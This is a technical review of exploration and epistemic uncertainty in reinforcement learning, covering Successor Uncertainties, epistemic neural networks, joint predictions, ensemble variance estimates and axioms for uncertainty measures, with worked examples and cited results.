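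In the experiments, the method's advantage was clearer on hard problems than on easy ones. On Chain, a five-state benchmark, it averaged a return of 3,473 over 500 seeds, against 3,465 for the closest competitor and 3,158 for posterior sampling. On a version of DeepSea with random rewards and transitions, a variant with a more exploratory prior solved every run, with 20 seeds per setting. None of the competing methods used an uncertainty Bellman equation, so the two approaches still lack a direct comparison.

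The method depends on the prior. Ma and Lee construct a choice between two actions in which the prior is confident and wrong. The uncertainty starts low, and with high probability the agent keeps choosing the worse action indefinitely. They find a related problem with the Normal-Gamma, a common prior. Under this prior, the uncertainty about a mean reward depends on the variance of the rewards seen so far. In a deterministic environment those rewards are identical, so the estimated uncertainty can fall to zero long before the data justify it. Sufficiently small prior parameters reduce this problem.

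## Is a variance for each action enough to choose well?

Even an agent that knew the exact posterior mean and variance of every value could explore very badly, because means and variances do not determine which values tend to be high together.

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) illustrate the gap with a coin in *From Predictions to Decisions*. One agent assumes that each toss lands heads with probability 2/3, independently of the others. A second agent assumes that every toss lands the same way, with probability 2/3 that all are heads and 1/3 that all are tails. Both agents give tails a probability of 1/3 on any single toss, so a test that scores one toss at a time cannot distinguish them. But the first agent gives ten tails in a row a probability of $1/3^{10}$, or about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives it a probability of 1/3.

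The epistemic variance of the coin's bias distinguishes the two agents, since it is zero for the first, who is sure of the bias, and 2/9 for the second. But suppose there are ten coins instead of ten tosses of one coin, and each coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. An agent might believe that all ten land the same way, or that each coin's result is independent of the rest. The variance of every bias is 2/9 under both beliefs, yet the probability of ten tails is 1/3 under the first and 1 in 59,000 under the second. The values of actions in different states can also depend on each other, and their individual variances don't show whether they do.

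### Ten choices in a row

An agent must choose left or right $N$ times in a row. Going right every time earns a reward, and a single left ends the episode with nothing. The agent has not found the reward yet, so it has no reason to prefer either action. Let $D_i$ be the value of right minus the value of left at step $i$, and let the agent's belief about each $D_i$ be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In each episode the agent draws values for all the $D_i$ from its belief and goes right wherever the drawn value is positive.

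The variances are the same in both cases, but the chance of going right every time is $2^{-N}$ if the differences are independent and 1/2 if they all equal one shared unknown $D$. With $N=10$, the agent waits an average of 1,024 episodes for its first complete attempt in the independent case and two in the shared case.

Even partial dependence helps a great deal. Suppose every left turn leads to the same exit, whose unknown value is $Y$, and let $D_i = X_i - Y$, where $Y$ and all the $X_i$ are independent with variance 1/2. Each $D_i$ still has variance 1, and any two have a correlation of 1/2. All of them are positive exactly when $Y$ is the lowest of the $N+1$ draws, which has probability $1/(N+1)$, or 1 in 11 for ten choices.

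The agent must also keep its draw for the whole episode. If it draws a new $D$ at every step, its chance falls back to $2^{-N}$, even though it believes in a single shared $D$. The assumed dependence between steps must also be correct. If the reward requires alternating right and left, an agent that believes in a single shared $D$ never tries that sequence, whereas an agent with independent draws still has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

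### Exact variances and posterior sampling

*Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018) generalizes this calculation to a result about posterior sampling. The full method samples an environment and solves it. Versions that need less computation keep a distribution over the value function of some reference policy, draw one function from it and take the action with the highest drawn value in each state.

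Janz and colleagues define two properties that such a distribution may have, relative to a belief over environments. It *propagates uncertainty* if its mean and variance for the value of every state-action pair match those the belief implies. Matching them is the goal of the uncertainty Bellman equation. The distribution *matches the posterior sampling policy* if acting greedily on its draws produces each policy with the same probability as sampling an environment from the belief and acting greedily on its value function. This second property concerns combinations of choices, because a policy specifies an action in every state.

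A distribution can have the first property and explore no better than chance. Suppose the values at different state-action pairs are independent and, within each state, the distributions of all actions' values are symmetric around the same centre. Reflecting every value around that centre turns a draw in which action $a$ is the best into one in which it is the worst. These two events are equally likely and cannot both happen, so each has a probability of at most 1/2. Because the values are independent across states, these probabilities multiply, and the agent executes any given sequence of $L$ actions with probability at most $2^{-L}$, whatever the variances are.

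The result requires a common centre, so it applies only to agents that have no reason yet to prefer one action. Agents are usually in this situation before the first reward in a task where rewards are rare. A designer could break the symmetry by starting all mean values above any attainable value, so that tried actions drop below untried ones. Janz and colleagues reply that this optimism can disappear quickly in a neural network, because training on visited state-action pairs may also lower the predictions for unvisited pairs.

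Posterior sampling does not need exact variances either. If a distribution matches the posterior sampling policy, we can add the same zero-mean random number to every value in each draw. The best action in each state and the means stay the same, but every variance becomes wrong. Janz and colleagues prove this differently, using noise drawn independently for each state-action pair. Their construction reproduces the probability of each action in each state but generally loses the dependence between states that their definition requires. The conclusion still holds, because adding a shared number leaves the whole policy unchanged.

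### Successor Uncertainties

Their method, Successor Uncertainties, obtains the dependence between values from a model of the rewards. It describes each state-action pair by a vector of features $\phi(s,a)$ and assumes that the expected reward is $\phi(s,a)^\top w$ for unknown weights $w$. The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted sum of the features that the agent will encounter under policy $\pi$, and TD learning can estimate them just as it estimates values. The value is then

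$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w.$$

Bayesian linear regression of rewards on features gives a normal posterior for $w$ with covariance $\Sigma$. For any two state-action pairs $x$ and $y$, it follows that

$$\operatorname{cov}\big(Q^\pi(x),Q^\pi(y)\big) = \psi^\pi(x)^\top\,\Sigma\,\psi^\pi(y).$$

In the three-state corridor, suppose action *b* in the third state ends the episode with an unknown reward of variance 0.5, and each state-action pair has its own feature. The successor features of $(1,a)$ and $(2,a)$ give the untried pair $(3,b)$ weights of 0.81 and 0.9, so the covariance of their values is $0.81\times0.9\times0.5 = 0.3645$. The variances of these values are 0.328 and 0.405, so their correlation is exactly 1, as it was across the five tables.

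Unlike the uncertainty Bellman equation, the formula also handles errors that many steps share. For the misjudged floor texture on the 100-step route, the successor feature is 100, so the formula gives the value the correct standard deviation of 10, whereas the recursion gave 1.

The method has a different weakness, which is that it treats the transition frequencies observed so far as the true probabilities. An action that led to a dead end on its only try is treated as certain to do so again. The method's two guarantees, exact propagation and a matching policy, hold only relative to this overconfident belief about transitions, and only once the successor features have converged. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that the method may underestimate uncertainty for this reason. They add that a single reference policy, the average of the sampled greedy policies, may not capture the uncertainty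 about which policy the agent will follow.

### Results on trees and Atari games

The test problem is a version of the ten choices. In each of $L$ states, one action leads onward and the other ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward. The action that leads onward varies at random from state to state. Janz and colleagues ran five seeds per method, for up to 5,000 episodes each. The uncertainty Bellman equation did no better than random actions. Neither did Bayesian Deep Q-Networks, which puts a separate Bayesian linear model for each action on top of a network's last layer. Successor Uncertainties and Bootstrapped DQN both solved large trees, but Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble of value networks from which the agent picks one member per episode, needed about 25 times as much computation.

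Successor Uncertainties succeeds here because the onward action leads to more unknown rewards than the action that ends the episode. Its value therefore has a higher variance, and it is positively correlated with the values of the earlier onward actions. A draw that favors going onward in the first state therefore tends to favor it later too. For an agent that has explored at random so far, with one feature per pair, Janz and colleagues prove that the chance of continuing onward exceeds 1/2 in a state visited $n$ times, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $n$. This guarantee is weak and doesn't limit the learning time. On a second benchmark, a chain of length $L$, the measured learning time grew roughly as $L^{2.5}$, compared with a published rate of $L^3$ for the ensemble with prior functions.

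The random assignment of actions matters. In many earlier benchmarks, the same action led onward in every state. Janz and colleagues show that a Bayesian Deep Q-Network with a single hidden unit solves such a tree, whatever its length, with probability 1/2 per episode, while ignoring the state. This is the case of one shared unknown, and the network succeeds only because the environment happens to have the same structure. Success on such a benchmark is poor evidence that an agent's joint belief is good.

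Successor Uncertainties had the highest median score on 49 Atari games, with 200 million frames of training and three seeds. The last column shows the number of games in which it outscored the other agent.

| Agent | Median score, % of human | Games above human level | Games won by Successor Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor Uncertainties | 209 | 38 | – |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 160 | 33 | 36 |
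| Uncertainty Bellman equation | 107 | 25 | 43 |
| DQN with random exploration | 100 | 24 | 42 |

These scores are weaker evidence about joint beliefs than the results on the trees, because the method also changes the network and adds two training losses, either of which could improve play, and the ensemble in the comparison had no prior functions. The gains are also uneven where rewards are rarest. On Venture the new agent scored 1,422, against 213 for Bootstrapped DQN, but on Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0, while Bootstrapped DQN scored 100 and the uncertainty Bellman equation scored 499.

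### Where a mean and a variance suffice

The points above concern agents that explore by sampling. An agent that instead takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound, $\bar Q + c\,\sigma$, uses only the mean and the variance, and Janz and colleagues accept that propagating uncertainty is desirable in that case.

The ten choices show how well this can work. Suppose rewards and transitions are deterministic and the agent keeps a table. An untried action has uncertainty 1, an action that ended the episode has uncertainty 0, and an action that led onward has the largest uncertainty found in the next state. The mean values are all zero until the agent finds the reward, so an agent using the confidence bound always heads for an action it has not tried and never repeats a left turn that ended an episode. Since there are only ten left turns, it reaches the reward by its eleventh episode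 at the latest. Independent sampling from pointwise variances takes 1,024 episodes on average, because it has to avoid the left turn by chance at all ten steps of the same episode.

A bandit that Wen and colleagues use to argue against single predictions supports the same reply. All but one of its $K$ actions give a reward of 1 or 0 with a known probability of 1/2. The last action gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent does not know which. The predicted distribution of the next reward is the same for every action, so an agent that relies only on these predictions needs on the order of $K$ steps to find the best policy. But the epistemic variance of the mean reward is 0.25 for the last action and zero for the rest. An agent that adds a bonus for this variance tries the last action first, which is the best first choice. The example is therefore evidence against predictions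 that mix noise with ignorance, but not against pointwise epistemic variance.

Separate estimates for each action fail when the agent has to choose several things at once. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films to a user of unknown type, with the goal that the user enjoys at least one. Film A appeals to almost every user of the first type and almost none of the second, and film B does the reverse. Films C and D are safer individually, since the user has an average chance of 0.62 of enjoying each, compared with 0.5 for A and B. But recommending C and D leaves a 13% chance that the user enjoys neither, while A and B together almost certainly include a film the user enjoys.

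A bonus for uncertainty could lead the service to choose A and B by luck, because their variances are larger. To rule that out, we can add a sequel to A that appeals to exactly the same users. A, B and the sequel now have the same mean and variance, so no rule based on those two numbers can distinguish the pair A and B, which almost always succeeds, from the pair A and its sequel, which succeeds half the time. Agents that explore in parallel face the same difficulty, because each should investigate something different, and separate variances do not show which actions share the same unknown.

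### Epistemic neural networks

For sampling and for choosing sets, the agent needs a network that can supply joint draws. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, define a general form for one. The network $f_\theta(x,z)$ takes, besides the input $x$, a random index $z$ from a fixed distribution $P_Z$. Each value of $z$ picks out one complete function, and variation across $z$ represents epistemic uncertainty. For a classifier, the joint probability of labels $y_1,\dots,y_\tau$ at inputs $x_1,\dots,x_\tau$ is

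$$\hat P(y_{1:\tau}) = \int P_Z(dz)\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}\operatorname{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x_t,z)\big)_{y_t}.$$

The product is inside the integral, so all the labels depend on the same $z$. If the output does not vary with $z$, the labels are independent under the formula, like tosses of a coin with a known bias. An ensemble is the special case in which $z$ selects a member.

The epinet is a cheaper case. It is a small network that adds a correction to an ordinary base network $\mu_\zeta$:

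$$f_\theta(x,z) = \mu_\zeta(x) + \sigma_\eta\big([\phi_\zeta(x)]_{\text{sg}},\,z\big)$$

Here $\phi_\zeta(x)$ are features taken from inside the base network, and $z$ is a vector of standard normal numbers. The correction has a trainable part and a fixed random part, called the prior function, which makes outputs vary with $z$ before any training. Training uses an ordinary loss on one example at a time, so the loss does not directly reward good joint predictions. Osband and colleagues prove that for linear models with normal noise and suitably perturbed training targets, the epinet's draws still converge to the exact posterior as the dimension of $z$ grows. They offer this result as a sanity check, and it does not extend to deep networks.

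*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) applies the idea to value functions in an agent called ENN-DQN. The agent draws one $z$ at the start of each episode and acts greedily on $f_\theta(\cdot,z)$ until the episode ends. In training, the prediction and the TD target use the same $z$, so the value function for each $z$ learns to be consistent with its own values at later states.

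### Equal on one prediction, different on ten

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) measured how much common methods differ in their joint predictions in *The Neural Testbed*. They generated classification problems from random neural networks with two-dimensional inputs, trained each method on between 1 and 1,000 examples, and scored its predictions for one input and for ten inputs jointly. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far a method's predicted probabilities are from those made with full knowledge of the problem, so lower is better.

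| Method | One prediction | Ten joint predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout (random passes through one network) | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling (slow, close to exact inference) | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A plain ensemble is hardly better than a single network at joint prediction. Adding prior functions to the ensemble improves its joint predictions considerably but does not change its score on single predictions.

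Methods with better joint predictions also tended to make better decisions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* reports results from a bandit with 1,000 actions whose rewards came from a random network. The correlation between the quality of a method's joint predictions and its performance after 50,000 steps was 0.73, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.81, while the correlation for single predictions was −0.01. The pattern was similar on bsuite, a collection of small reinforcement learning tasks. Only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions consistently solved the large sizes of bsuite's DeepSea problems. The epinet was somewhat sensitive to the scale of its prior function.

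The correlation near zero is less striking because, after tuning, the methods barely differed on single predictions, which left almost no variation that could correlate with anything. The joint scores also don't isolate the dependence between inputs, because they reflect covariances, and a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. An ensemble whose members hardly disagree scores badly even if its correlations are right, and larger pointwise variances would then be part of the fix. The tree experiments are better evidence about dependence, because a proof there shows that no choice of variances could make independent draws work.

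How accurate a joint prediction has to be is also unclear. Wen and colleagues bound the regret of a form of posterior sampling in a bandit with $K$ actions that pay 0 or 1. If the agent's joint predictions for $\tau$ rounds of outcomes have a KL divergence of at most $\epsilon$ from the exact ones, the regret after $T$ steps is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 KT\log K} + \Big(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}} + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\Big)T.$$

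The first term is the known bound for exact posterior sampling, and the second accounts for the approximation. With ten actions, reducing $K/\sqrt{2\tau}$ to 0.01 per step takes joint predictions over 500,000 rounds. The bound is far from a practical requirement, since joint predictions over two rounds are enough to identify the informative action in the bandit with one unknown payment. Wen and colleagues only conjecture that similar results hold for reinforcement learning with many steps.

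They also disagree with Wang, Sun and Grosse (2021), who found that joint likelihood scores add little in practice to scores on single predictions. The choice of test inputs may explain part of the disagreement. Osband and colleagues note that when inputs have many dimensions, a test may need a very large number of uniformly sampled inputs to reveal differences that single predictions miss. They therefore use a special sampling scheme for image classification. Under that scheme, an epinet made better joint predictions on ImageNet, a large image collection, than an ensemble of 100 networks.

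More recently, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) applied joint predictions to drug discovery in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*. They choose batches of molecules to test, which is the two-film problem on a larger scale. On synthetic data, they compared epinets with different prior functions. The variants performed similarly on single predictions but differed on joint ones, where a prior function pretrained on random smooth functions did best. The test functions came from the same family as the pretraining data, which favored that variant. In a search of 46,000 compounds for inhibitors of EGFR, a protein that cancer drugs target, the pretrained epinet needed a fifth as many rounds as a greedy search to match its best find, averaged over 20 seeds. Most of those compounds were artificial decoys with simulated measurements.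 On a real library of molecules, the reduction in rounds was up to tenfold. Each round is a choice among molecules with no later states to plan for, so the experiment tests joint predictions of outcomes but not learned value functions.

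## What does variance leave out even when the belief is right?

An agent must choose between two actions. It knows the first is worth 0. Its belief about the value of the second has mean −1 and variance 1, and we assume this belief is the correct posterior given its data. Only one value is unknown, so any mistake comes from reducing the belief to its mean and variance, not from ignoring dependence between values.

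On present knowledge the agent should take the first action. Learning the true value $X$ of the second would change that choice only if $X$ is above 0, so the expected gain from learning it is $\mathbb{E}[\max(X,0)]$. This is the value of perfect information that Dearden and colleagues used, and it depends on the shape of the belief:

| Belief about the second action | Chance that it beats 0 | Expected gain from learning the truth | Chance that it is below −2 |
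|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 16% | 0.083 | 16% |
| 10% at 2, 90% at −1.33 | 10% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 90% at −0.67, 10% at −4 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

An agent that adds $c$ standard deviations to the mean gives the second action a score of $-1+c$ in every row. If $c$ is below 1, it never tries the action, and if $c$ is above 1, it tries the action even under the third belief, where the action cannot be better. Suppose that trying the action once reveals its value. That trial loses 1 on average, so under the second belief it raises expected total reward if the agent will face the same choice more than five more times. Under the Gaussian belief, the agent must face the choice more than twelve more times, and under the third belief the trial never raises expected total reward.

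Randomizing the choice does not fix this if the random draws depend only on the mean and variance. The method of O'Donoghue and colleagues draws from a normal distribution, so it would take the second action 16% of the time in every row. Drawing from the beliefs themselves would lead to taking it 16%, 10% and 0% of the time, which at least avoids it in the third row, where it has no chance of being better. A cautious agent that subtracts one standard deviation has the same problem with bad outcomes. It values the action at −2 in every row, although the worst case is −1.33 under the second belief and −4 under the third.

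Variance is enough if every belief is Gaussian. The gain is then $\sigma\varphi(m/\sigma)+m\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $m$ is the mean minus the value of the best known action, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and distribution function. For $m=-1$ the gain rises from 0.083 at $\sigma=1$ to 0.40 at $\sigma=2$, so if two actions have the same mean, the more uncertain one is more worth investigating. But beliefs about values can easily be lopsided. Where rewards are rare, most untried actions yield nothing and a few yield a reward, which gives a belief like the second. A possible trap gives a belief like the third.

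Another measure of spread would not help, because the gain depends on where the probability lies relative to the value of the alternative action, and spread doesn't measure that. The second and third beliefs are mirror images of each other around −1, so they have the same entropy as well as the same variance. Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026), in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, propose measuring the size of the smallest set of values that holds a given share of the probability. They point out that the interval of one standard deviation around the mean misleads when a belief is skewed or has two peaks. Under the second belief, that interval runs from −2 to 0 and leaves out 2, the only value that would make the action worth trying. But if we blur each point into a narrow band, the smallest set with 68% of the probability lies inside the band at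 −1.33, so it also leaves out 2. The set has the same size under the third belief.

### Estimates from a few members

In practice the agent estimates the variance from $N$ functions, so the estimate has sampling error. Suppose the $N$ predictions at a state-action pair are independent draws from a Gaussian belief, and the agent divides the sum of squared deviations by $N-1$. The standard error of the estimate, relative to the true variance, is then $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$.

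| Members | Relative standard error | 95% interval for the true variance, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141% | 0.2 to about 1,000 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.77 to 1.35 |

Most published ensembles are small. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023) use five networks in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) use ten in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, and they report that Clements and colleagues used two. Dividing by $N$ instead of $N-1$ also lowers the variance estimate by a fifth when $N=5$.

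Small ensembles do worse on lopsided beliefs. If five members draw independently from the second belief in the example, there is a 59% chance that all five values are −1.33. The estimated variance is then zero, and the agent has no sign that the action could be worth 2.

The error also doesn't average out over the states of a trajectory, because the same $N$ functions supply the estimate at every state. In the corridor, if the five tables happen to give a third of the true variance at $(3,b)$, they also give a third of it at $(2,a)$ and $(1,a)$.

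Choosing the highest or lowest variance estimate makes the error systematic. Suppose ten actions have the same mean, which the agent knows, and a true standard deviation of 1, and that an ensemble of five networks estimates each variance independently. The largest of the ten variance estimates is typically about 2.2 and the smallest about 0.21. An exploring agent picks the largest, so its bonus is 1.5 instead of 1. This does little harm, because trying the action brings the networks' predictions together and shrinks the bonus.

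An offline agent that subtracts one standard deviation picks the action with the smallest variance estimate. Its penalty is 0.46 instead of 1, so the TD target is 0.54 higher than intended, and the agent collects no new data that could correct it. If the same shortfall recurs at every step, bootstrapping with $\gamma=0.99$ turns it into an error of more than 50. With 100 ensemble members, the smallest variance estimate is about 0.8 and the penalty is 0.89. Pessimistic agents therefore need larger ensembles than optimistic ones to make equally good decisions, at least when many actions compete.

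Common tests may not reveal a noisy variance. In *Quantification vs. Reduction*, Kelen, Jung and Benczur find that uncertainty about the variance has almost no effect on likelihood scores in regression. These scores evaluate the predicted distribution of outcomes, which includes the noise. After 100 tries of the noisy action in the one-state world, the variance of the rewards is 27.6 and the epistemic variance of their mean is 0.276. Doubling the epistemic part increases the total by 1%, far too little for a likelihood score to detect.

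### The units of reward

Variance is in squared units of reward. If a designer counts rewards in cents instead of dollars, every value grows by a factor of 100 and its posterior variance by 10,000. The score $\bar Q + c\,\sigma$ still ranks the actions in the same order, because both terms grow by the same factor. A bonus proportional to the variance can change the order, and a fixed threshold for declining tasks now means something different.

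An ensemble's variance may not change when the rewards are rescaled. The five tables in the corridor disagree about the untried action because of their initial values, which run from −1 to 1 regardless of the rewards. The standard deviation is therefore 0.71 whether the reward for leaving the corridor is 1 or 100, but an agent prefers the untried action only if $c$ is above 1.4 in the first case and 141 in the second. The designer can normalize the rewards or widen the initial values, but either choice sets the size of the uncertainty estimate where there is no data. Conformal rescaling, which multiplies the estimates by a factor fitted to held-out errors, can correct their scale but not the order of the actions' variances.

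A ratio of two variances has no units. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues divide the epistemic variance by the aleatoric variance. They derive the ratio from a Gaussian belief with variance $\sigma^2$ about an unknown mean. One observation with noise variance $\sigma_x^2$ reduces the variance of the belief to $\sigma^2\sigma_x^2/(\sigma^2+\sigma_x^2)$, and the entropy of the belief falls by

$$\Delta H = \tfrac12\log\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_x^2}\Big).$$

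This information gain measures how much the agent would learn from one more observation. With an epistemic variance of 0.276, the gain is 0.005 if the noise variance is 27.6 and 0.35 if the noise variance is also 0.276, so the epistemic variance alone does not distinguish the two cases. In a deterministic environment, the true noise is zero, and the ratio of epistemic variance to noise variance is infinite until the agent knows the value exactly. The priorities then depend on small errors in the estimated noise.

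### Noise in returns taken for ignorance

Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. The variance of that distribution gives an uncertainty estimate from a single network, but Carrasco-Davis and colleagues note that this variance converges to the aleatoric uncertainty.

Confusing noise with ignorance also affects which past experience an agent learns from. Many agents store transitions in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. Prioritized experience replay, a widely used variant, samples transitions with large absolute TD errors more often, on the assumption that the agent can learn the most from them. But a TD error includes the noise in its target. Suppose an agent in the one-state world has learned that the noisy action's mean is exactly 2. Rewards of −5, −2, 2, 5 and 10 still give absolute errors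 of 7, 4, 0, 3 and 8, an average of 4.4, while the steady action gives 0. The agent therefore keeps replaying the noisy action's transitions, even though it has nothing more to learn from them.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use the information gain as the priority instead. They estimate the noise as Clements and colleagues do, but their epistemic term is

$$\hat{\mathcal E}_\delta = \hat{\mathcal E} + \delta^2,$$

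where $\hat{\mathcal E}$ is the disagreement between members and $\delta$ is the gap between the TD target and the ensemble's mean prediction. They add the gap because members that all start from the same values, or that collapse to the same prediction during training, have no disagreement even when they are wrong.

However, including the gap makes the estimate sensitive to noise again. The target contains a sampled reward, so for the noisy action $\delta^2$ still averages 27.6 after the agent has learned the mean. Dividing by the aleatoric variance compensates for this, because the ratio then averages about 1 at noisy pairs, whatever their noise level. The noise may be one reason why Carrasco-Davis and colleagues got unsatisfactory results when they used $\hat{\mathcal E}_\delta$ as the priority without dividing. Their own explanation is that the size of the epistemic uncertainty does not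 show how easily more data would reduce it.

They first tested the method on a bandit with five actions that all have a mean reward of 2, but whose standard deviations range from 0.1 to 2.1. Averaged over ten seeds, TD-error priorities sampled the noisiest actions too often. Information-gain priorities produced more accurate estimates, about as accurate as those from priorities based on the true distance to the mean, which a real agent cannot know. Priorities based on visit counts were more accurate than TD-error priorities but less accurate than information-gain priorities. In a grid world with noisy rewards near the start and a larger fixed reward at the end, TD-error priorities oversampled the noisy region, and information-gain priorities led to faster learning over 300 seeds.

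On 57 Atari games, with three seeds each, an agent with an ensemble of ten return distributions had the highest median score when it used information gain to prioritize replay. The same agent with TD-error priorities did worse, so the ensemble and return distributions alone do not explain the improvement. These results support removing noise from replay priorities, but they do not isolate the value of the epistemic variance, because the priority combines it with the gap to the target and the estimated noise.

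### Axioms for measures of uncertainty

When several statistics can summarize the same belief, one way to choose among them is to list the properties any measure of uncertainty should have and check which statistics have them. Most work of this kind concerns classification. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that a single vector of class probabilities can express noise but not ignorance about which probabilities are right. To express ignorance, a model needs a second level, a belief $Q$ over vectors of class probabilities $\theta$.

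The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty at this second level is the mutual information between the class and $\theta$. It equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, criticized this measure for violating reasonable requirements. Sale and colleagues then proposed variance as a replacement. For each class $k$, with $Y_k=1$ if the class occurs and 0 otherwise,

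$$\operatorname{var}(Y_k) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta_k(1-\theta_k)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{var}(\theta_k)}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

and a weighted sum over classes gives the overall measure. The two epistemic measures compare as follows:

| Requirement for epistemic uncertainty | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | yes | yes |
| Zero only if the belief is a single point | yes | yes |
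| Largest when the belief is uniform | no | no |
| Grows when the belief spreads out around the same mean | yes | yes |
| Unchanged when the belief shifts without changing shape | yes | no |

Wimmer and colleagues claimed that mutual information also fails the fourth requirement, but Sale and colleagues dispute this. Entropy is concave, so spreading the predictions around a fixed mean lowers their average entropy and raises the mutual information. Variance also meets the remaining axioms, which concern aleatoric uncertainty and groups of classes, though one holds only if all classes have equal weight.

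The third requirement is controversial, as Sale and colleagues concede. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is unknown. A uniform belief over that chance has a variance of 0.083, while a belief that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, has a variance of 0.25. A single toss would settle the second case completely, so it is odd to insist that the uniform belief contains more reducible uncertainty. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) finds that variance does meet the requirement for total uncertainty, which is equal for these two beliefs because they imply the same chance of heads.

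The disagreement is over the last requirement. If a uniform belief between 0.45 and 0.85 shifts to between 0.3 and 0.7, its variance stays at 0.013, but the mutual information falls from 0.030 to 0.027 even though the belief is no more precise. Sale and colleagues consider this drop a defect of mutual information, because a measure of knowledge should not depend on how noisy the outcome is.

The choice between variance and mutual information made little difference in their experiments. They used ensembles of five networks to detect images from a dataset not used in training, and scored each measure by the probability that it is higher for an unfamiliar image than for a familiar one. Over four pairs of datasets, variance scored 0.882, 0.959, 0.761 and 0.999, and mutual information scored 0.895, 0.969, 0.760 and 0.998.

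None of these results applies directly to value functions, whose predictions are real numbers. There is no uniform belief over all real numbers, so the third requirement has no direct counterpart. Entropy has a new problem because its continuous version can be negative, as it is for a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 (−0.88). It also changes with the units of reward. *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2026) proposes axioms for real-valued predictions. Goring and colleagues call this approach circular because it defines "more uncertain" as "having a larger variance" and then finds that variance satisfies the axioms.

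Goring and colleagues define a belief as becoming more spread out when probability moves from dense regions to sparser ones. Variance can fall when this happens. Suppose a value is equally likely to lie in either of two narrow bands, from −1.1 to −0.9 or from 0.9 to 1.1. The variance is 1.0. Spreading the probability evenly from −1.1 to 1.1 leaves the mean unchanged but lowers the variance to 0.40. The agent is now less certain by their definition, although the lower variance suggests that it is more certain.

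Their definition also favors their own measure, because it ignores the distance between the two bands, as the size of a region does. They defend the definition by showing that it amounts to comparing how far each density is from uniform. Distance matters for a value function, because confusing −1 with 1 is a worse error than confusing 0.9 with 1.1.

Their experiments do not settle the question for value functions either. They ranked predictions by uncertainty on three kinds of synthetic data, using ensembles of ten networks and 20 repetitions, and a version of their measure that averages over all sizes of region beat variance and entropy each time. But the measures had access to the true density, and the task was to predict the most probable value, whereas a Q-function is by definition a mean.

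### Letting the loss choose the measure

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reject the search for axioms. They argue that a measure of uncertainty follows from the loss by which one judges predictions. Subjective risk is the expected loss when the outcomes come from the model's own predicted distribution and the prediction being scored is the true one. For an ensemble that predicts returns with means $\mu_\theta$ and variances $\sigma_\theta^2$, squared loss and a true mean $\mu$ give

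$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\theta}\big[(\mu - Y)^2\big] = \underbrace{(\bar\mu-\mu)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{var}_\theta(\mu_\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\sigma_\theta^2]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

With squared loss, the middle term is the ordinary variance of the ensemble's means. Replacing squared loss with log loss, which scores the probability given to the outcome, turns it into mutual information. Alamri and colleagues recover many other published measures in the same way.

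This explains the disagreement about shifted beliefs. Under log loss, an error of 0.1 in a probability adds more expected loss near 0 or 1 than near one half, so a belief of fixed width is more harmful near the boundary. Under squared loss, the location makes no difference. On this view, requiring epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when a belief shifts amounts to preferring one loss over another. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, using a different family of scores. These scores use a kernel, a function that compares two outcomes, which determines how sensitive the measure is to extreme values.

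The decomposition also shows that whether disagreement counts as "epistemic" depends on how the agent uses the ensemble. If the agent will act on one randomly chosen member, disagreement is uncertainty about which member that will be, but if it treats the average of all predicted distributions as a single model, the same disagreement becomes part of that model's predicted noise. Neither term includes the bias, an error that all members share, and computing it would require knowing the truth. Alamri and colleagues therefore exclude bias from uncertainty, whereas Jimenez, Juergens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, count it as epistemic because a better model would reduce it.

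TD learning minimizes a squared error, so this argument seems to favor variance for value functions. Sale and colleagues interpret variance in classification as the expected reduction in squared error from learning the truth, and the same arithmetic holds for values. In the example with two actions, learning the second action's value reduces the expected squared error from 1 to 0 under all three beliefs, so they are equally bad as predictions and have the same variance.

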